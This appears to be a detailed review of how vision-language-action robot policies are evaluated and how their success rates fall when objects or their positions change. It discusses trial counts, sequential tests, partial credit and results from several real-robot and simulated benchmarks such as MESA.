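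Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) run each policy ten times on each of the 120 tasks in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA. They estimate that the margin of error for a single task is about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50% and 19 points when it is near 90%. They therefore treat results on individual tasks as a rough guide and compare policies on the total. With 100 trials, the margins shrink to about 10 and 6 points. They recommend at least 100 trials for conclusions about one task or for differences of less than 10 points between policies.

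A hundred trials per policy are too few to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. With separate trials for each policy, a tester would detect that difference only about a third of the time. Matching the starting scenes would improve the odds, but a 10-point margin of error on each rate is too wide to resolve a 10-point difference.

### Stopping early

A tester who fixes the number of trials at 100 has to run them all, even if one policy is far ahead after 30. Stopping as soon as an ordinary test gives a significant result would produce more false positives, because each look at the data is another chance for a lucky streak to produce one. Vincent and colleagues warn that their confidence bounds no longer hold if a tester keeps running trials until there are enough favourable results.

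Sequential tests allow the tester to look after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one called N-SCORE, which checks whether a new policy is better than an old one. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester updates a running total X, which starts at 1:

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new policy's result and r₀ the old one's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. X behaves like the money of a gambler who keeps betting on the new policy, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that money staked each time. This share can depend on earlier results but must be set before the next result is known.

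The tester stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the new policy is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet, and by Ville's inequality the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check X as often as they like.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, for instance, X grows by 50% when only the new policy succeeds, shrinks by 50% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss bring X to 25.6, which ends the test. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins to end it.

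Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing Toyota Research Institute results on five tasks in simulation and five on real robots. They report that combining early stopping with partial credit required about 70% fewer trials in simulation and 45% fewer on hardware than the original fixed numbers. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the sequential tests they compared required 25% to 35% fewer trials in simulation and 16% to 25% fewer on hardware.

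The savings also depend on how different the policies are. On the hardware task of setting up breakfast, N-SCORE with partial credit needed only 12 trials per policy, but on another task, which involved a bicycle rotor, no test was conclusive within the 50 available trials. Distinguishing an 87% success rate from an 85% one would probably still take thousands of trials.

Sequential tests also need independent trials, so stopping early does not make up for having too few objects. Ten trials with the same sponge could be enough to cross the test's threshold, but the result would apply only to that sponge. A tester who stops early should not report an ordinary Wilson interval, because its formula assumes a fixed number of trials. Abuelsamen recommends a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

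### Partial credit

A tester can also learn more from each trial by giving partial credit. In the sponge task, the robot might earn 0.25 points for each of four steps: removing the lid, grasping the sponge, carrying it over the pot and dropping it in. A robot that removes the lid and grasps the sponge but drops it beside the pot would then score 0.5 instead of 0.

Average scores and success rates can differ a lot. In Yang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed 13.5% of trials on the most complex tasks but had an average score of 0.44 out of 1. Even its failed trials averaged 0.35. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake task on two real arms, one policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 but nearly always failed when lifting the pancake to serve it, so an engineer would know to record more demonstrations of that step.

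Partial credit makes a comparison more sensitive, but it compares policies' average scores rather than how often they succeed. On two of the Toyota Research Institute's hardware tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, Snyder and colleagues could show that one policy had a higher average score, but none of their tests could show within 50 trials per policy that it succeeded more often.

The partial-credit score and the success rate can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy A always removes the lid but then fails to find the sponge, while policy B completes the task, putting the sponge in the pot, in 20% of trials and does nothing in the rest. A has the higher partial-credit score (0.25 versus 0.20), but its success rate is 0%, compared with 20% for B.

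Credit for removing the lid is especially misleading in a test of new positions or new objects. The lid is the same as in the demonstrations, so a policy can earn that quarter of a point without locating or recognizing the sponge. If its success rate falls from 80% to zero after the sponge moves, its average score is still at least 0.25 if it removes the lid in every trial. To measure the effect of the shift, a tester should separately score the steps that depend on the sponge.

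A robot can also make mistakes in a trial that scores 1. Yang and colleagues show a trial in which the robot put an orange in a bin without being told to, but the trial still counted as a success because the required objects ended up in the right place. Their benchmark therefore records wrong-object grasps, drops and collisions separately from the score. On a real robot, the person running the trials can do the same with a short list of yes-or-no questions, including whether the gripper went to the correct object first.

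## What do real-robot tests find?

In most real-robot tests, success rates fall when the objects or their positions are new, but the size of the drop varies widely, even for the same policy. With objects in new positions, π0's success rate fell by about 5 percentage points in one team's test and 52 points in another's. The two teams used different robots and different amounts of training data, and they probably also differed in how much the new positions differed from those in training.

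### Four policies on a two-armed robot

The small loss comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues that compared ACT, OpenVLA-OFT, RDT-1B and π0 on the two-armed ALOHA Mobile. Besides putting a sponge in a pot, the robot had to wipe a paper plate with a sponge (the Clean Dish task), pull a laptop bag's zipper from one end to the other, and fold a pair of shorts twice. The team ran ID, spatial and combined tests of each policy on every task, with random positions and orientations in the spatial and combined tests. They used the same random starting scenes for all policies and alternated between policies.

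Zhang and colleagues give the number of trials as 50 for each policy, task and test, which makes 2,400 in total. These are the average success rates over the four tasks:

| Policy | ID | Spatial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

π0 did best in all three tests. ACT was a clear second in the ID test, but in the combined test it did no better than the two policies that had hardly learned the tasks in the first place. The results for single tasks show the contrast between ACT and π0 more sharply. Each cell gives the ID, spatial and combined success rates in that order.

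| Task | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Dish | 86%, 36%, 12% | 87%, 85%, 81% |
| Sponge in pot | 85%, 32%, 10% | 83%, 80%, 73% |
| Unzip bag | 22%, 3%, 0% | 67%, 56%, 37% |
| Fold shorts | 0%, 0%, 0% | 52%, 46%, 43% |

On Clean Dish, ACT and π0 look equally good in the ID test, but they are 69 points apart with new objects in new positions, far more than chance could explain.

π0's own losses are harder to interpret. The 5.5-point drop in its average with new positions could be chance, since the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points even if every rate comes from 50 independent trials. The 13.8-point drop in the combined test is too large for that. More than half of it comes from the zipper task, where π0 fell from 67% to 37%. A zipper tab is tiny, so an error that would not matter with a sponge can make the gripper close on fabric instead.

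When π0 succeeded at Clean Dish, it took an average of 15 seconds in the ID test and 34 seconds in the combined test, a slowdown that the success rates don't show. Its times on the other three tasks hardly changed.

For the shorts-folding task, Zhang and colleagues trained every policy twice, with 100 and with 200 demonstrations. With 100, no policy succeeded in the ID or spatial test. With 200, π0 reached the rates in the table, but the other three policies still never succeeded.

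### Were the positions and the training comparable?

Zhang and colleagues write that the demonstrations for each task covered diverse positions and orientations. They do not report how far the random positions in the spatial test were from the demonstrated ones. Some test positions may have been well inside the training range, which would make the spatial test partly an in-distribution test and help explain why π0's performance dropped so little.

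However, ACT learned each task from the same demonstrations as π0 and was tested on the same starting scenes, yet it still lost 50 points on Clean Dish. The spatial scenes therefore did differ from the ID scenes in a way that can affect a policy. The results support the comparison between ACT and π0 better than they support the claim that π0 can handle new positions in general.

The study did not test new objects in the old positions, so it shows their effect only at random positions. π0 scored 8 points lower on the combined test than on the spatial test, losing about an eighth of its successes. ACT scored 12 points lower, losing more than two thirds of its successes. The new objects included bags of another colour or material, shorts in other colours, and a toy donut in place of the sponge. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many there were for each task.

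The study also doesn't show why π0 did better than ACT. π0 is much larger and had extensive pretraining, some of it on similar hardware. *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* (Skrodelis, 2026) lists ALOHA among the robots in π0's pretraining data. For training on the new demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues list 3,000 steps with 2 examples each for ACT and 30,000 steps with 32 examples each for π0. If "step" means the same thing for both, π0 received 160 times as many examples. These differences matter to a researcher who wants to know what makes a policy robust, but not to a buyer choosing between the two finished policies.

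OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B had a different disadvantage, because each had to learn all the tasks with a single policy, while π0 and ACT had a separate policy for each task. Neither reached 30% on any task, even in the ID test. Zhang and colleagues observe that these two did almost as well with new objects as with old ones in random positions, and interpret this as a sign that they understood objects better than ACT did. But both had already scored 15% or less in the spatial test, so their scores had little room to fall. In the combined test on Clean Dish, these two and ACT all scored 12% or 13%.

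The low starting point may be due more to the fine-tuning than to the policies. In an overview of earlier studies, Skrodelis lists success rates of 51% to 100% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that its developers fine-tuned for an ALOHA robot. Those rates are for other tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but they strongly suggest that OpenVLA-OFT can work on this kind of robot.

Some of the published percentages are also impossible given the trials described. With 50 trials scored as success or failure, every success rate must be a multiple of 2%. But 20 of the 35 nonzero rates for the four tasks are odd, including π0's 87% on Clean Dish. RDT-1B's 1% on the zipper would require at least 67 trials, because one success in fewer trials rounds to 2% or more. Zhang and colleagues may have run more trials in some conditions, averaged several rounds or given partial credit, but they do not explain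 the numbers. They also give π0's success rate for moved bags as 56% in a table and 58% in the text. Discrepancies like these are far too small to account for the gap between ACT and π0, but they make differences of a few points unreliable.

### The 180 failures

To find out how the policies failed, Zhang and colleagues replayed videos and logs and classified each failure by the earliest error that led to it. They report the following shares for 180 failures:

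| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Gripper in the wrong position or at the wrong angle for the grasp | 32% |
| Letting go at the wrong time or in the wrong place | 18% |
| Gradual drift during a long movement | 15% |
| Not doing what the instruction asked | 10% |
| Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Movement out of step with the plan | 6% |
| Misunderstood words | 6% |

The remaining 4% presumably fall into another of their categories, in which a policy's output collapses under unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most failures come from small errors in geometry and timing rather than from misunderstanding the task.

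The count is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Zhang and colleagues say they reviewed all unsuccessful trials, but their success rates imply about 1,760 failures on the four tasks, roughly ten times the 180 they counted. They do not explain how they chose those 180, which also include failures in simulation. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B produced about 62% of the failures on the real robot and π0 only about 12%, so a representative sample would mostly describe the two policies that had barely learned the tasks. The categories also overlap. If a policy misjudges the depth of a sponge and the gripper closes above it, the failure could go in the first row or the fifth.

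The shares also combine all three tests, so they can't show whether moving or replacing an object makes the robot miss its grasp more often or go to the wrong object more often. That is a separate dispute, and there is better evidence on it.

A policy's training affects which errors it can make. In one published example, a robot told to put the sponge in the pot began to wipe the dish instead. Only OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B had learned both tasks, so one of them must have made this mistake. A π0 policy trained only on the sponge task had not learned to wipe the dish, so it could not have confused the two.

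### The cube test

Zhang and colleagues added a small test in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a one-armed robot and three coloured cubes. They tested public versions of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT without training them further for the task. In in-distribution trials, π0 picked up the red cube 60% of the time, the green one 70% and the blue one 80%. In shifted trials, the rates were 55%, 68% and 75%. OpenVLA-OFT never picked up the right cube, and neither policy stacked one cube on another.

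The losses of 2 to 5 points are consistent with the small loss on the real robot, but they do not isolate the effect of position. In the shifted trials, the team shuffled the cubes and changed their spacing, but also changed the brightness and angle of the light and put an extra object on the table. The in-distribution condition is also unclear, because the paper describes the cubes as being in fixed places at the centre of the table in one passage and in random places by default in another.

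Changing the instruction had a much larger effect than any of this. π0 picked up the blue cube in about 75% of trials when that was the whole instruction, but in only about 35% when the instruction was to put the blue cube on top of the red one.

### A much larger loss in Samsung's test

Peng and colleagues at Samsung measured the 52-point loss when they tested their policy, H-VLA, against four others on a two-armed Agilex robot. The three tasks were picking up two bottles, one with each arm; passing a bottle from the right arm to the left; and lifting a pot with both arms. The team recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and fine-tuned every policy on all 150.

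| Policy | ID | New positions | New scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-VLA | 93% | 83% | 66% |
| π0 | 83% | 31% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 31% | 50% |
| MolmoAct2 | 70% | 36% | not tested |
| CogACT | 50% | 24% | not tested |

H-VLA, π0 and π0.5 were each tested in 60 in-distribution (ID) trials, 90 trials with new positions and 78 with new scenes and objects. The success rates for these three policies all correspond to whole numbers of successes, unlike the ALOHA figures. Success rates for π0 and π0.5 fell by far more than the margin of error. In the handover task, π0 succeeded in all 20 ID trials but in only 9 of 30 when the bottle started in a new position.

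These results come from H-VLA's developers, who had less reason to tune the competing policies, π0 and π0.5, as carefully as their own. But π0 succeeded in 83% of ID trials, so it had clearly learned the tasks, and poor tuning alone doesn't obviously explain why its performance collapsed only when objects were in new positions.

The disagreement with the ALOHA study more likely comes from how the two teams chose positions. Peng and colleagues excluded the test positions from the demonstrations and spread them across the area both arms could reach, whereas the ALOHA demonstrations already covered many positions. Zhang and colleagues also gave π0 at least twice as many demonstrations per task and let it specialise in one task at a time. Moving a bottle may also be more disruptive in the handover, because the right arm has to grasp it differently and still meet the left arm at a workable spot.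 Since all these factors differ between the two studies, nobody can tell from the results how much each one contributed. The Samsung figures are more relevant for an engineer who expects objects well outside the demonstrated positions.

π0 and π0.5 did worse with new positions than with new scenes and objects, while H-VLA did worse with new scenes and objects. H-VLA is designed to handle changes of position. It first predicts where the gripper should be the next time it opens or closes, in coordinates relative to the camera, and then computes the movement to get there. If outside tests confirm its results, they would show that a policy trained on 50 demonstrations per task can handle moved objects without a large drop in performance. The results for new scenes and objects do not isolate instance shift, because the backgrounds changed too.

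### New colours and shapes in a light box

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, University of Texas at Dallas, May 2026) describes a better test of new objects, which other laboratories can rebuild for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant, and the tester matches every starting scene to a reference image.

The team recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks and trained seven policies on all 500. It also mapped where the target objects stood in the demonstrations and chose test positions that were not too close to those spots. Even in-distribution (ID) trials therefore use somewhat new positions, though still within the demonstrated range.

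Five of the tasks involve moving or folding objects and have both ID and shifted versions. The shifted scenes mostly introduce new colours, new shapes or new pairings of familiar things, such as a red bowl on an orange coaster. In the task of collecting blocks, there can also be more blocks than before. With five trials per task, each policy had 25 trials of each kind, and adding up the published results gives these numbers of successes:

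| Policy | ID (of 25) | Shifted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17 | 12 |
| π0 | 11 | 11 |
| SmolVLA | 8 | 11 |
| X-VLA | 6 | 3 |
| ACT | 4 | 3 |
| Diffusion transformer | 4 | 2 |
| Flow-matching transformer | 3 | 1 |

The top four are pretrained VLA policies. Together they succeeded in 42 of 100 ID trials and 37 of 100 shifted ones. The other three, which learned from the 500 demonstrations alone, fell from 11 successes in 75 ID trials to 6 in 75 shifted ones. There are too few trials to show that pretraining reduces the drop, but the results suggest that new colours and shapes usually lower a pretrained policy's success rate much less than new positions lowered π0's in the Samsung test.

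The bread task comes closest to a pure instance shift. The demonstrations used a toy croissant and a small toy bun, and three of the five shifted scenes replaced them with a toy donut. The other two kept the old bread but used a yellow plate instead of a red or blue one. π0.5 succeeded in all five scenes, and π0 and SmolVLA each succeeded in four. These results look better than those of Gao and colleagues, whose three policies nearly always failed with a baby carrot and a small knife. Toy bread is soft and easy to grasp, which may be why its shape mattered less. In the block-stacking task, where a slightly wrong grip makes the block slip, the best policy succeeded in only two of five in-distribution trials, and none succeeded in more than one of five shifted trials.

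Huang and colleagues report that π0.5 averaged 54% in ID trials, which covered ten tasks, and 35% in shifted trials, which covered eight. Three of the eight shifted tasks require the robot to repeat an action a certain number of times, such as shaking a pepper pot four times after training on smaller numbers. All the policies did badly on these three tasks, but the failures have little to do with recognizing objects.

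The team also checked whether the results would carry over to another robot. Someone who had never worked with the test built a second light box and arm at a different site, and the team ran four of the policies there without new training. Across five ID tasks, the average success rate was 49% on the original robot and 48% on the copy. Across three shifted tasks, it was 55% on the original and 50% on the copy. The team had picked these tasks because the policies did well on them the first time, so we would expect a small decline from chance alone. This is good evidence that a careful copy of the test gives similar average results, at least on tasks the policies can do.

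### π0.5 after a few dozen demonstrations

The least favourable results come from Skrodelis's master's thesis at the University of Tartu. Skrodelis adapted π0.5 to a UR5e, a single robot arm, to pick up objects from a table and place them. The policy did not work without fine-tuning. Skrodelis then trained 87 versions on up to 50 demonstrations before choosing one. Using more than 10 demonstrations did not improve the results.

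To test generalisation, Skrodelis changed one factor at a time across 17 conditions from seven axes of the ★-Gen taxonomy. Average task progress, a measure that gives partial credit, was 80% in the in-distribution test and 40% across the changed conditions. The robot never completed the task under a changed condition.

The 40% figure covers more than moved or replaced objects. Some conditions changed the objects' shape or the scene's height and clutter, but others moved a camera, changed the surface colour or swapped the gripper. The policy coped with the new gripper but followed changed instructions poorly, and its performance fell more when the wrist camera moved than when the shoulder camera did. The ID score may also be somewhat too high if Skrodelis used similar trials to choose among the 87 versions.

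No changed trial succeeded, which is still striking because some of the changes were fairly mild. In the light box, the same policy finished almost half of the shifted trials after training on 500 demonstrations. The thesis covers one task on one robot, so it can't show that the number of demonstrations caused the difference. But a laboratory that adapts an open policy with a few dozen demonstrations is in much the same position as Skrodelis, and should not count on the results that better-equipped teams report.

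### What developers report

None of these teams tested π0.7 or Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics policies, so their results can't show whether the newest policies lose less performance on new object positions and new objects. The claim that π0.7 can do some dexterous tasks without fine-tuning comes from its developers, Ai and colleagues.

Results from earlier Physical Intelligence policies are a reason to wait for outside tests. The company reported that π0.5 can handle everyday objects in homes absent from its training data, but it also warns users of its open policies that it does not expect every attempt to succeed. According to Skrodelis's summary, the PAL Lab at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of the related π0-FAST without fine-tuning it for the lab. The conditions were favourable because this version had already been trained on demonstrations from the same type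 of arm. It completed 24% of the pick-and-place trials, and its average task progress across all seven kinds of task was about 42%. In another study, π0 without fine-tuning never grasped the object on a Mobile ALOHA. On the same type of robot, it succeeded in more than 80% of Zhang and colleagues' in-distribution trials of Clean Dish and the sponge task after training on 100 demonstrations of each.

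Developers also tend to emphasise how much a policy improves on an earlier one, which doesn't show whether it loses less performance under new conditions. For example, in *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a training method called AGRA on a humanoid robot from the Chinese company XPENG. AGRA applies to world action models, which differ somewhat from standard VLA policies because they predict a video of what will happen next and derive the robot's movements from it. One task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, and the other was to open a steamer and move a bun.

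In the ID test, AGRA raised the success rate from the older method's 34% to 80%. Qiu and colleagues also report a 32% improvement with new object instances, which they describe as stronger robustness. If that figure means percentage points, AGRA's lead shrank from 46 points in the ID test to 32 with new instances, so its success rate fell by 14 points more than the older method's when the objects changed. AGRA started from a higher rate and was still the better policy in both tests, but its advantage with new objects would then come from a higher success rate overall, not from a smaller drop.

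## What happens in simulation when position and object are changed separately?

In a simulator, a tester can change an object and its position separately and repeat the same scene for every policy. Wilcox and colleagues at Georgia Tech built MESA for this purpose. It has a training set of 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks for a single Franka arm, and another of 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a pair of YAM arms. For each robot, the team fine-tuned every policy on that robot's training set, then tested it on an in-distribution (ID) suite and four suites that each introduce one kind of change.

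### The five suites

A typical single-arm task is "put the tomato in the pan". Objects can stand anywhere in an area 80 cm wide and 35 cm deep, except that in the demonstrations for ten of the tasks, the object the robot has to pick up (a tomato, water bottle or rolling pin) is always in the same half of that area. The spatial suite repeats these ten tasks with the object in the other half.

The other tasks use the whole area, so the demonstrations include reaches into the held-out half, but for other objects. The spatial suite therefore tests new pairings of object and position more than it tests movements into new regions, which makes it easier than a test in which no demonstration enters the held-out half.

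The instance suite repeats 20 tasks with object models that are not in the training set. The team held out some of the ordinary models of peaches, squashes and wine bottles, and used AI-generated models for the other ten kinds of object. The category suite has 20 tasks with new kinds of object, such as a beet, and sometimes a new destination, such as a pot. The composite suite has 20 tasks that combine familiar steps in new ways.

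Every scene, including those in the ID suite, has its own arrangement and set of distractors. To check that policies need the instruction, Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 randomly chosen instructions. Its success rate dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to do the right task.

### Where 7,000 demonstrations come from

People recorded only 1,125 demonstrations for the single arm. An improved version of a program called MimicGen produced the rest. At each moment t of a recording, let O be the object's pose (its position and orientation) and E(t) the gripper's. For an object in a new pose O′, the program moves the gripper to

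E′(t) = O′ · O⁻¹ · E(t)

The product O⁻¹ · E(t) is the gripper's pose relative to the object, so the gripper repeats the same approach and grasp at the new place. The program can also join the grasp from one task to the placement from another, creating demonstrations of tasks nobody recorded. For the two-armed robot, the program produced 4,681 demonstrations this way, and people recorded the other 2,152, mostly of movements that need both arms.

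### Results by suite

The team ran 50 trials per task. PG-FM in the table below is π0 without its robot pretraining, so it learned to act only from MESA's demonstrations. These are the single-arm success rates:

| Suite | Tasks | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 | PG-FM | GR00T-N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 70 | 62.8% | 46.5% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 25.0% |
| Spatial | 10 | 68.6% | 53.6% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 23.2% |
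| Instance | 20 | 55.4% | 39.1% | 34.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Composite | 20 | 46.7% | 28.9% | 27.5% | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Category | 20 | 26.4% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 7.7% | 14.1% |

For π0.5, the 95% intervals are 61–64% for ID, 64–73% for spatial, 52–59% for instance and 24–29% for category. They do not include variation between training runs, because the team trained each policy only once.

A small diffusion policy without a vision-language model succeeded in 1.6% of ID trials, although the same implementation reached 90.7% on a 90-task part of LIBERO, where the scenes vary much less.

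Scores on the composite tasks varied widely. On the 12 tasks with a familiar structure, such as putting a known object on a different known surface, π0.5 averaged 65%, about the same as on the ID suite. On the four tasks that require two objects instead of one, it averaged less than 5%.

New categories caused the worst results, and the suite averages understate their effect because most category tasks only require placing something in or on an open container. π0.5 succeeded in about 71% of trials on ID tasks of that type, compared with 29% on the category tasks.

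### The same tasks before and after a change

π0.5 scored higher on the spatial suite than on the ID suite because the spatial suite consists of easier tasks. On the ID versions of the same ten tasks it scored 73.0%, so moving the objects actually lowered its success rate by 4.4 points.

The matched comparisons below use averages of the published results for individual tasks. Each cell shows the success rate before and after the change, with the difference in points in brackets.

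| Policy | New half of the table, one arm | New instances, one arm | New instances, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.0 → 68.6 (−4.4) | 64.7 → 55.4 (−9.3) | 71.6 → 48.1 (−23.4) |
| π0-FAST | 60.0 → 53.6 (−6.4) | 49.6 → 39.1 (−10.5) | 56.8 → 36.7 (−20.1) |
| π0 | 64.6 → 42.2 (−22.4) | 42.9 → 34.0 (−8.9) | 48.8 → 23.9 (−24.9) |
| PG-FM | 40.6 → 35.0 (−5.6) | 29.2 → 22.7 (−6.5) | 46.4 → 28.6 (−17.9) |
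| GR00T-N1.6 | 46.0 → 23.2 (−22.8) | 23.9 → 22.7 (−1.2) | 46.3 → 36.7 (−9.7) |

The margin of error is about 6 points for the new half of the table and 4 to 5 points for the new instances. A chart in an earlier draft by Wilcox and colleagues shows slightly higher starting rates for the single-arm instance tasks, which would make the drops on those tasks up to 3 points larger.

GR00T-N1.6 lost half of its successes when the objects were in new positions, and π0 lost about a third. The losses of the other three policies are close to the margin of error. Moving the object hurt π0 and GR00T-N1.6 more than replacing it did, but the reverse may well be true for π0.5.

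Three objects are too few to show how robust π0.5 is to new positions. Its success rate fell from 90% to 82% with the tomato and from 75% to 62% with the water bottle, but rose from 49% to 57% with the rolling pin. Without the rolling pin, the average drop would have been about 10 points instead of 4.

That is still far from the 51 points that π0.5 lost in Peng and colleagues' real-robot test. In MESA, π0.5 was trained on 7,000 demonstrations instead of 150, and these covered both halves of the table with other objects. Either difference could explain much of the gap, as could the change from simulation to hardware.

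The effect of a new instance also depends heavily on the object. π0.5's success rate at putting cheese on a plate fell from 84% to 28% with a new piece of cheese, but its success rate at putting a fish in a pan rose from 72% to 80% with a new fish. The project's website, *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (2026), has videos in which three policies trained on a red bell pepper have trouble finding a green one, and some pick up a mango instead.

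In the two-arm suite, four of the five policies lost more than 17 points on new instances. All the new object models in that suite are AI-generated. In the single-arm suite, π0.5 lost 12 points on the AI-generated models and 6 on the held-out ordinary ones, so the source of the models may matter. But the differences between objects are so large that this gap could be due to chance.

### The language-following rate

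A policy can fail by doing the wrong task or by not completing any task. To tell these apart, Wilcox and colleagues have the simulator check after each failed trial whether the robot completed a distractor task, meaning a plausible task that the instruction did not ask for. They then calculate the language-following rate

L = S / (S + D)

where S is the success rate and D the share of trials that end with a distractor task completed. Suppose the instruction is to put an orange in a basket, and there are also an apple and a bowl on the table. The distractor tasks are then the apple in the basket, the apple in the bowl, the orange in the bowl and the bowl in the basket. If the robot does the right task in 60 of 100 trials, a distractor task in 15 and neither in 25, then L = 60/75 = 80%.

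Working backwards from the published values of S and L gives this breakdown for π0.5 on the single-arm suites:

| Suite | Right task | Distractor task | Neither | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 63% | 9% | 28% | 87.6% |
| Spatial | 69% | 13% | 19% | 84.5% |
| Instance | 55% | 17% | 28% | 76.9% |
| Composite | 47% | 11% | 43% | 81.5% |
| Category | 26% | 33% | 40% | 44.1% |

With new categories, π0.5 completed a distractor task more often than the correct task. With new instances, it completed distractor tasks almost twice as often as in the ID suite, while the share of trials in which it completed no task stayed the same. This comparison is rough because the suites contain different tasks, but it suggests that π0.5 often acts competently on the wrong object.

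When π0.5 confused objects, it often mistook an apple for a peach or a tomato, which look similar. The small diffusion policy's mistakes had much less of a pattern.

L ignores trials in which the robot completes nothing. If the robot reaches for the apple and drops it, the trial counts in neither S nor D, even though the policy chose the wrong object. A policy could therefore raise its L by getting worse at handling distractors. L also doesn't distinguish wrong objects from wrong destinations. Picking up the correct fruit, the orange, but putting it in the bowl counts against the policy as much as putting the apple in the basket.

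### Does preserved web knowledge explain who copes?

Fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a vision-language model learned from the web. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, warns that attaching an untrained action expert can damage the model's knowledge of what words and images mean. Knowledge insulation prevents this by stopping the action expert's training signal from changing the vision-language model. The vision-language model instead learns from movements written as discrete tokens.

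Wilcox and colleagues suggest that policies handle new positions better if their training preserves their web knowledge. Consistent with this, moving the objects reduced performance only a little for π0.5, which they describe as insulated, but a lot for π0. Performance also fell only a little for PG-FM, which never went through the long robot pretraining that might have eroded its web knowledge.

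GR00T-N1.6 does not fit this explanation, since it lost more performance than any other policy when the objects moved, even though its fine-tuning left the vision-language model unchanged. Fine-tuning π0.5 with and without insulation also made little difference, so any benefit from insulation would have to come from its earlier training. It is unclear whether that training used insulation, because *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) distinguishes the original π0.5 from a later insulated version and says the original trained the vision-language model and the action expert jointly, as π0 did.

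The idea works better for new objects. GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell the least on new instances with either robot, although with one arm it started at only 24%. On new categories with two arms, it had the highest success rate of the fine-tuned policies, at 26.1% compared with 18.6% for π0.5.

A proper test would change only the insulation. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained the same model on the same data with and without insulation. Without it, the policy had trouble following instructions. Running both versions on MESA's matched spatial tasks, with many more than three objects, would show whether insulation also helps with new positions. Unfreezing GR00T-N1.6's vision-language model and repeating its tests would also help.

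### A language model without robot demonstrations

Wilcox and colleagues also connected GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to the two simulated arms without training it on any of their demonstrations. At each step, the model received the instruction, three camera images, and the positions of the arms and grippers, but no object coordinates or depth measurements. It output target positions, and ordinary control software moved the arms there.

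| Suite, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 41.2% | 68.7% | 47.0% |
| Spatial | 41.8% | 70.5% | 46.2% |
| Instance | 43.9% | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| Composite | 34.7% | 37.5% | 22.1% |
| Category | 52.4% | 18.6% | 26.1% |

GPT-6.1-Sol did no worse with new instances or categories than on the ID suite. It had no MESA training, so the objects were not new to it in the way they were to the other policies, and its scores can help show whether the new objects are simply harder. On the 18 instance tasks it scored 44%, compared with 45% on their ID versions, while π0.5 lost 23 points on the same tasks. This suggests that most of π0.5's loss came from unfamiliarity with the objects.

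The check is rough because the team ran only 10 trials per task to limit costs. The 1-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The high category score is also partly due to the mix of tasks. In the ID suite, GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 64% of ordinary pick-and-place trials, but in only 27% of handoffs and 13% of tasks with cabinets or boxes. Handoffs make up a smaller share of the category suite, which accounts for about 4 of the 11 points between its score and the lower ID score.

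GPT-6.1-Sol is also too slow to control a real robot this way. Its computing time was typically 13 times as long as the time the robot spent moving.

### More demonstrations or more tasks?

To see what extra data contributes, the team fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on 10, 50 and 100 demonstrations per task, with the same number of training steps each time. The draft by Wilcox and colleagues includes these single-arm success rates:

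| Suite | π0 with 10, 50, 100 | π0.5 with 10, 50, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 8.8%, 38.3%, 43.1% | 53.5%, 64.0%, 62.8% |
| Spatial | 4.6%, 36.4%, 42.2% | 61.6%, 70.6%, 68.6% |
| Instance | 6.4%, 27.1%, 34.0% | 47.3%, 51.3%, 55.4% |
| Composite | 5.3%, 23.0%, 27.5% | 40.0%, 44.7%, 46.7% |
| Category | 8.7%, 11.9%, 11.6% | 32.1%, 28.5%, 26.4% |

π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task did better than π0 with 100 on every suite. What a policy learned before fine-tuning can evidently matter more than a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. But "10 demonstrations per task" still means 700 in total, many more than a laboratory would record for a single job.

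On new categories, π0.5 got worse as the number of demonstrations rose, losing 5.7 points between 10 and 100 demonstrations. The draft suggests that more fine-tuning data may weaken useful abilities from pretraining. The loss is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, but there was only one training run for each amount of data.

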